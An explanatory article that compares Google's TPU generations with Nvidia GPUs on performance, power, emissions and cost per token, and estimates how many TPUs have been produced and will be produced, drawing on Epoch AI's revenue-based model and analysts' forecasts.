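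Faster HBM cannot be the reason, because the A100 has 1.7 times v4's bandwidth and more than twice its capacity. On-chip memory, which holds data close to the arithmetic units, is a better candidate. TPU v4 has about 160 megabytes of it and the A100 has 40. Google's production programs ran about 1.2 times as fast with all of v4's on-chip memory as with most of it switched off. The network matters too. All the chips in a v4 pod share one dedicated network, while A100 systems linked small groups of GPUs tightly and used InfiniBand, a general data-centre network, between groups. When Google simulated v4 with a similar mixture, communication between chips took 1.2 to 2.4 times as long. Since chips spend only part of their time communicating, the engineers thought training as a whole might slow by as little as 10%.

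Google's engineers were less sure why v4 drew less power than the A100. Its large arrays use each input 128 times, compared with four times in the A100's small ones, so it reads on-chip memory less often. The A100 also has about 100 times as much register memory, to keep thousands of threads running, and a die about 40% larger. The engineers wrote that they could not say definitively how much each difference contributes.

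#### The 60% utilisation figure

Google's figure of about 60% average utilisation in language-model training corresponds to one run. Training PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, sustained 57.8% of v4's peak over 50 days, or about 159 trillion operations per second per chip. The run shows that v4 could keep its arrays busy for weeks on a large, well-tuned job. It doesn't show how v4 compares with the A100, because nobody trained PaLM on that chip. The figure is also far above v4's fleet average, which was about 17% according to Google's later emissions data. It measures *hardware* utilisation, which counts every operation the chips perform, including any they repeat to save memory.

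#### Objections to the comparison

Google tuned its software for its own chip, but Nvidia had the same opportunity in MLPerf, and for the power test Google reran Nvidia's own 64-chip submission. The choice of tests is a more serious problem. Google's paper charts results for five MLPerf benchmarks but bases its range on BERT and ResNet, the two that Graphcore, the maker of a third chip in the comparison, had also entered. Neither is a large language model, although such models made up 31% of v4's production work in 2022. Both are also so small that when thousands of chips share one model, the result depends heavily on communication between the chips as well as on the chips themselves.

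Critics also asked why Google had not compared its chip with the H100, which Nvidia announced in 2022, a year before the paper appeared. The engineers replied that none of the three big clouds offered the H100 by the time they submitted the final text. They considered the A100 the right match because it and Google's chip both entered service in 2020 and both use 7-nanometre technology. The comparison is a fair test of two designs from the same period, but it was much less useful to a cloud customer in 2023, who would soon be able to rent an H100.

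The evidence on power is weaker than the evidence on speed. Google compared power on only two workloads at one system size, and it measured the two chips differently. It read the A100's power from Nvidia's monitoring software on rented Microsoft Azure machines, and measured v4's in its own data centre. The v4 readings are at least plausible, since they were 2 to 8% above the chip's average in production.

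The figures also cover only the chips and their HBM. Google argues that counting the network switches would favour v4 further. Counting hosts would probably reduce v4's advantage, because both systems have one host for every four chips. If hosts added, say, 100 watts per chip on each side, v4's power advantage would shrink from 1.93 to 1.6 on BERT and from 1.33 to 1.2 on ResNet.

#### The claim of 20 times lower emissions

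The same paper claims that v4 in Google Cloud uses about 3 times less energy and causes about 20 times lower emissions than a contemporary chip in a typical company's own data centre. Most of that has nothing to do with the chip. The engineers start from a chip advantage of 2. They then compare buildings by power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total electricity divided by the part that reaches its computers, which was 1.57 for the world average and 1.10 for Google:

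2 × 1.57 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 2.85 times the energy

Finally, they compare the electricity supply. The global average was 0.475 kg of CO2-equivalent per kilowatt-hour, and Google's Oklahoma site, after its purchases of renewable energy, was at 0.074:

2.85 × 0.475 ÷ 0.074 ≈ 18.3 times the emissions

The chip therefore accounts for a factor of 2, the building for 1.4 and the electricity for 6.4. An A100 in the same Oklahoma building would also benefit from the building and electricity factors.

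Another version of the abstract gives the energy saving as about 2 to 6 times. That matches the paper's estimate for the chips alone, which is roughly 2 times against the A100 and 6 times against Graphcore's chip. Including the buildings would raise the range to about 3 to 9 times, so only the "3 times" version fits the claim. The upper end is less reliable because Google used a TDP of 300 watts for Graphcore's chip rather than a measured average.

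### Trillium and Ironwood in MLPerf

MLPerf has not yet provided a similar comparison for Google's newest chips. taekim reported in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* that Google entered Trillium, but not Ironwood, in version 6.0 of the inference tests in 2026. Nvidia was the only company to submit results for every model. In June 2026, Nvidia reported that 8,192 Blackwell GPUs had completed the Llama 3.1 405B training benchmark in 7.07 minutes. That time is of little use for judging TPUs unless Google enters the same benchmark with a system of similar size.

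Outside MLPerf, *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) compared Trillium with the A100, which is four years older. Trillium had higher utilisation on all five workloads. It completed steps twice as fast on two of the three inference workloads, and 3 and 40 times as fast on the two training workloads. The 40-fold gap cannot come from the chips alone, since Trillium's peak is only 2.9 times the A100's. The researchers averaged the available entries for each platform, and they attribute the training gaps largely to the time the GPUs spent communicating.

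### Cost per token depends on the price list

Tests against Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) mostly compare rented machines, and their results seem to contradict each other. Aigazine reported tests of the language model Llama 3.3 70B by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. At 30 tokens per second per query, a million tokens cost $1.06 on the H100 and $5.13 on Trillium. Trelis, in *TPU vs GPU*, also found Trillium about five times as expensive as an H200. But *Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU* (2026) found TPUs cheaper than H100s for training and inference.

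Dividing each result by the number of chips shows that the tests agree on one point, that the Nvidia chip was faster:

| Test | Chips | Speed per chip | Cost, TPU against GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trelis, inference, 8 requests at once | 8 Trillium, 1 H200 | H200 about 7 times as fast | $2.85 against $0.57 per million tokens |
| Gemma 4, inference, 4,096-token context | 8 Trillium, 2 H100 | H100 2.4 times as fast | $4.96 against $8.44 per million output tokens |
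| Gemma 4, training | 4 v5p, 2 H100 | H100 1.2 times as fast | $56 against $119 per run |

In the Trelis test, eight Trillium chips produced only about 8% more tokens per hour than a single H200. Eight requests are very little work for eight chips, so the result is better evidence of how Trillium performs under light loads than of what it can do when busy.

The two Gemma results favor TPUs because the test used Google Cloud's on-demand rates, at which an H100 costs $11.06 an hour. Trelis paid $2.99 an hour. A customer who could rent H100s elsewhere at that rate would have paid about $2.28 per million output tokens, less than half as much as on Trillium, and $32 for the training run, against $56 on v5p.

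The Gemma paper also overstates its total saving. It describes TPUs as 1.82 times cheaper for one training run plus a day of inference, but its cost table gives that ratio for an hour of inference and a ratio of 1.14 for a day.

Ironwood does better against Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The research firm SemiAnalysis tested it with InferenceX, an open benchmark that originally covered only Nvidia and AMD chips. At 100 tokens per second per user, Ironwood cost about $0.181 per million tokens, 18% less than Nvidia's B200 ($0.222) and 34% less than the B300 ($0.276). The result covers one pattern of use, with about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Google helped prepare the test, and the tests of both companies' chips left out some optimisations that large services rely on, such as processing prompts and generating answers on separate chips.

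A lower cost per token does not mean that Ironwood is faster than a B200, because a slower chip can still cost less per token if it is cheap enough. It also doesn't show which chip uses less energy, since the hourly cost of a chip covers far more than electricity. Google's published efficiency gains for Ironwood don't show this either, because they are relative to its own earlier TPUs.

The main public claim about the eighth generation comes from a supplier, Broadcom, which helps Google produce TPUs and began production shipments of TPU 8i in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts on the September results call that 8i's performance was comparable to, if not better than, that of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPU. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* noted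 that Tan presented Broadcom's products as superior to Nvidia's throughout the call. Tan did not specify a workload or number format, and it is unclear whether he meant speed per chip or per system. Customers could not yet rent 8i to check the claim.

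## How many TPUs exist, and how can outsiders tell?

Google does not publish how many TPUs it buys or runs. Outside estimates imply that suppliers delivered roughly 8 million between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2026, with the combined peak speed of 7 to 8 million Nvidia H100s. Most of the evidence comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, which infers the number of chips from what Google pays for them.

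### From Broadcom's revenue to a chip count

Google designs the overall architecture of a TPU. Broadcom does the physical design, orders the chips from the manufacturer TSMC and sells them to Google. Broadcom also reports its revenue from AI chips every quarter, which gives outsiders a starting point. For its 2024 fiscal year, which ended about two months before the calendar year, the calculation goes like this:

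1. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $12.2 billion.
2. Its managers said on earnings calls that custom accelerators, the category that includes TPUs, made up about 65 to 70% of that revenue. Networking products made up the rest. This leaves $8 to 8.5 billion.
3. The other main buyer of custom accelerators was Meta, which reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom. Subtracting that leaves $7 to 7.5 billion for Google.
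4. Dividing Google's spending by the average price of a TPU gives the number of chips.

The price isn't public either, so Epoch AI estimates what each chip costs to make. It adds up the processor die, the HBM, the packaging that joins them, and a remainder for power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing. It then allows for Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs:

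price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

At a margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch AI considers anything from 50 to 65% plausible. The bank UBS estimated 55%, while Broadcom's Hock Tan rejected a suggestion of 45 to 50% in early 2026. Assuming a 65% margin instead of 50% raises the estimated price by 43% and lowers the estimated chip count by 30%.

The mix of chips matters even more. The median cost estimates are about $2,700 for a v5e and $6,000 for a v5p, so if Google spent $7.25 billion on just one type, it got either 2.7 million v5e or 1.2 million v5p chips. Epoch AI's quarterly table lists 1.45 million v5e, 0.52 million v5p and 0.21 million Trillium chips for calendar 2024, about 2.2 million in total. Google says little about this split, so Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with industry experts. It assumes that production switches quickly from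 one generation to the next, separately for the cheaper inference chips and the larger training chips.

Google's share of Broadcom's AI revenue is also less certain for 2025. That revenue was almost exactly $20 billion, including around $13 billion from custom accelerators. Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion to Google, mainly because analysts put Google's share of the custom accelerator revenue at about 90%. To account for all these uncertainties, Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges. Most of the resulting 90% intervals extend from about two-thirds of the median to about 1.5 times the median.

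### Converting chips to H100-equivalents

An Ironwood has nearly 12 times the 8-bit peak of a v5e, so a plain chip count says little about computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database therefore also counts in H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides each chip's peak 8-bit rate by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. For Ironwood:

4,614 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 2.33 H100e

Like any peak figure, this ignores memory, networking and software.

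Trillium is harder to convert to H100 equivalents (H100e) because the result depends on the number format. Its INT8 rate is twice its BF16 rate of 918 trillion operations per second, which makes it worth 0.93 H100e, the value Epoch AI uses. That value is also reasonable for 16-bit work, because the H100's 16-bit peak is about half its 8-bit peak. But Trillium runs FP8 no faster than BF16, so it is worth only 0.46 H100e to a developer who trains or runs models in FP8.

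Epoch AI's table covers production from November 2022 to 2 November 2025. Its medians add up to 5.7 million TPUs and 3.1 million H100e, and Trillium accounts for 2.1 million of the H100e. The table rates Trillium, v5e and v5p by their INT8 performance. Using Trillium's FP8 rate instead would cut the H100e total by a third, to about 2.05 million. Also using the 16-bit rates for v5e and v5p would cut it to 1.7 million. The discrepancy should shrink as Ironwood, which has native FP8, takes over production.

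The table below shows what $7.25 billion, the midpoint for 2024, would have bought if Google had spent it all on one kind of chip at Epoch AI's prices.

| Chip | Median price | Chips (millions) | H100e per chip | Total H100e (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $2,700 | 2.7 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| v5p | $6,000 | 1.2 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Trillium | $4,100 | 1.8 | 0.93 | 1.64 |
| Ironwood | $12,000 | 0.6 | 2.33 | 1.41 |

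The split between v5e and v5p greatly changes the chip count but has almost no effect on total compute. Total compute depends more on how early Trillium replaced v5e, because a dollar spent on Trillium bought three times as many H100e.

### How the estimates have moved

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that Google's TPUs amounted to at least 600,000 H100 equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Google's TPU chips give it the world's largest AI computing power*. The estimate drew on reports from two semiconductor research firms and predates the revenue model.

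On 29 January 2026, Epoch AI revised the model after feedback from experts, without new information from Google. Its estimate of TPU compute rose by 36%, but the number of chips rose by only 5%. The main change was to assume an earlier switch to newer generations, with Trillium dominant by the first quarter of 2025. The same money buys about a third fewer Trillium chips than v5e chips, but far more compute. Epoch AI also lowered its assumed margins, which reduced the estimated price of every chip and pushed the count back up.

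Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly three quarters of it in TPUs and the rest in GPUs, and ranks it as the largest owner of AI compute at that date. Some press reports mistook these numbers for chip counts. Ben's Bites' *Google controls ~25% of global AI compute*, which summarises a Financial Times article, lists "3.8M TPUs and 1.3M GPUs". The quarterly data show that the first number is in H100e. Epoch AI's table reaches 2.8 million H100e by the end of September 2025, and Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives 976,000 for the fourth quarter, for a total of about 3.8 million.

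The number of TPUs was higher than the number of H100 equivalents, because most TPUs were weaker than an H100. The table lists 5.7 million TPUs by 2 November. The year-end total was about 5.9 million if the rest of the year's output was all Ironwood, or about 6.4 million if it was all Trillium.

According to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, by Josh You of Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second, and the total compute shipped doubled to 2 million H100e. That is 2.5 H100e per chip, slightly more than an Ironwood provides, so the shipments probably included some eighth-generation chips, unless the difference is due to rounding.

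A short version of the revenue method gives a similar count. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports AI chip revenue of $16.7 billion for Broadcom's third fiscal quarter. If 65% came from custom accelerators and 78% of that from Google (HSBC's forecast share for 2026), Google paid about $8.5 billion, enough for 700,000 Ironwoods at $12,000 each. But the price is uncertain. One research firm put it at $8,000, and the same money would then buy over a million.

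Adding the 2026 shipments to the total for 2025 gives 7 to 8 million H100e and roughly 8 million chips. The range mainly reflects the start of 2026, which falls between the two sets of figures. The true uncertainty is wider than this range, because a mistake about Broadcom's margin or Google's share would push the estimates for many quarters in the same direction.

### Checking the model against other evidence

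Electricity provides a rough independent check. SemiAnalysis reported that in September 2024 Google had "millions" of TPUs in data centres drawing over 1 gigawatt (GW), a report Epoch AI cited when it made its first estimate. Epoch AI's current model counts 2.7 million TPUs produced between November 2022 and September 2024, with a combined TDP of about 770 megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) multiplies TDP by 1.74 to allow for the rest of the server, which would bring the total to 1.3 GW. That is compatible with the SemiAnalysis figure, but "over 1 GW" sets no upper limit, and Google was also still running older TPUs that the 1.3 GW excludes.

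Analysts' counts of TPU shipments in 2025 are somewhat lower than Epoch AI's. *博通大跌之际，这家投行放出“大卫星”*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives about 2.4 million, while Epoch AI's data imply 2.6 to 3.1 million. The gap is small for estimates of this kind.

Epoch AI's chip estimates for two other companies can be checked against disclosed numbers. Its revenue model for Nvidia gave 4.3 million Hopper GPUs where Nvidia reported 4 million, and 2.5 million Blackwell GPUs where Nvidia reported 3 million. It had no such revenue figures for Amazon's Trainium2, so it estimated 2.5 million chips from the size of data centres. Amazon then disclosed 1.4 million. The TPU model is closer to the Nvidia one because it starts from reported revenue. But almost all of Nvidia's revenue comes from its own product line, whereas Epoch AI has to estimate how much of Broadcom's revenue comes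 from Google.

Epoch AI also studies how much of the world's chip-packaging capacity TPUs use. That work can't confirm the chip count, because it takes the number of TPUs from the same sales data.

### TPUs produced, owned and used

Through the end of 2025, Epoch AI counts nearly every TPU as Google's, which is a reasonable approximation. It stops working in 2026, mainly because Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a deal for up to a million TPUs. According to The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two*, Anthropic gets 400,000 Ironwoods from Broadcom in finished racks, worth an estimated $10 billion, and rents the other 600,000 from Google Cloud. Google never owns the TPUs that come from Broadcom, and it can't use the rented ones for its own models, though it owns them.

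The Broadcom deal also complicates the revenue method. Its $10 billion works out to $25,000 per chip, about twice the estimated Ironwood price of $12,000, because the racks contain much besides the chips. Dividing the $10 billion by $12,000 would give 830,000 chips instead of 400,000.

Google has also started selling TPUs itself. EconoTimes' *Evercore Sees Google TPU Sales Reaching $113 Billion in 2028* (2026) reports that Google Cloud began recording revenue from TPU systems in the quarter ended 30 June 2026. Once sold, those chips are no longer part of Google's fleet.

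Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind used 1.58 million H100e across all chip types in December 2025 (90% interval 1.0 to 2.5 million). That was about 30% of Google's total. Much of the rest served cloud customers and products such as advertising. Anthropic used an estimated 1.19 million H100e, but about half of its capacity, measured by power, was probably Amazon's Trainium2.

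Several other things separate the number of TPUs produced from the number in operation:

- **Delivery lags.** Tan told analysts in September 2026 that Broadcom could ship "significantly more" chips but wondered whether customers would deploy them on time, as CRN reported. For Nvidia chips, Epoch AI assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters between sale and use. If TPUs take as long, 1 to 3 million H100e of those shipped by the third quarter of 2026 were not yet running.
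- **Retirements.** Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips. Scrapping every TPU it counts from before 2024 would remove 1.1 million chips, but only about 200,000 H100e.
- **Older chips.** The data begin in November 2022, so they leave out v1 to v3 and the first years of v4. Even a million extra v4 chips would add only 140,000 H100e.
- **Other suppliers.** TrendForce reports that the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek, as well as Broadcom, has been reserving factory capacity for TPUs. Figures that start from Broadcom's revenue miss any chips that MediaTek supplies.

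The retirements and older chips affect the chip count much more than the compute total. Lags matter for both because so much of the total is new. About 40% of the compute in Epoch AI's TPU estimates shipped in the second and third quarters of 2026.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Forecasts of annual TPU volumes differ by a factor of about three for 2027 and five for 2028. The lowest comes from an expert whom a research firm interviewed for Third Bridge's *Wrapping up 2025*. TrendForce cites figures that Taiwan's Commercial Times got from supply-chain sources, apparently in late 2025. Duprey's *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027* (2026) reported a higher number in August. For 2028, TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026) gives a July forecast by the Taiwanese financial firm Fubon. The highest is from the bank Mizuho, based on a "channel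 check", meaning enquiries among suppliers.

| Forecaster | Date | 2026 (millions) | 2027 (millions) | 2028 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third Bridge's expert | end of 2025 | 2–3 | 3–4 | |
| Commercial Times' sources | late 2025 | | 5 | 7 |
| Wolfe Research | by June 2026 | | | about 7 |
| Mizuho's channel check | June 2026 | 4.3 | 10.7 | over 35 |
| Fubon | July 2026 | | | up to 15 |
| Forecast reported by Duprey | August 2026 | | 8.8 | |

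Shipments so far are more consistent with the lower estimates for 2026. Broadcom shipped about 1.3 million TPUs in the second and third quarters together. If fourth-quarter shipments grow by 30%, in line with Broadcom's guidance for AI revenue, the total for the year will be around 3 million. It would reach Mizuho's 4.3 million only if MediaTek also shipped a large number.

Mizuho's figure of 35 million TPUs for 2028 is very hard to believe. The Wallstreetcn article points out that it is five times what Mizuho's own model had predicted. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* expects shipments of custom AI server chips from all companies to pass 15 million that year. At Ironwood's estimated price, 35 million TPUs would cost $420 billion, while Broadcom expects about $230 billion of AI revenue in 2028 from all its customers and products.

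The 15 million TPUs that Fubon forecasts would cost $180 billion on the same basis, more than Broadcom would earn from all custom accelerators if their share stays near 65%. This forecast therefore also depends on MediaTek or on cheaper chips. Shilov (2026) reported in *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028* that such volumes could push Google to use Intel's manufacturing business.

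Google may sell a growing share of its TPUs to outside customers instead of adding them to its own fleet. The investment bank Evercore expects these sales to reach $75 billion in 2027 and $113 billion in 2028. Anthropic's deal has grown to cover 3.5 GW of capacity coming online in 2027, according to The Next Web. At about 1.7 kilowatts for each Ironwood chip and its share of the server, that would be about 2.1 million chips, or fewer if newer generations draw more power. Google would still own any chips that Anthropic rents.
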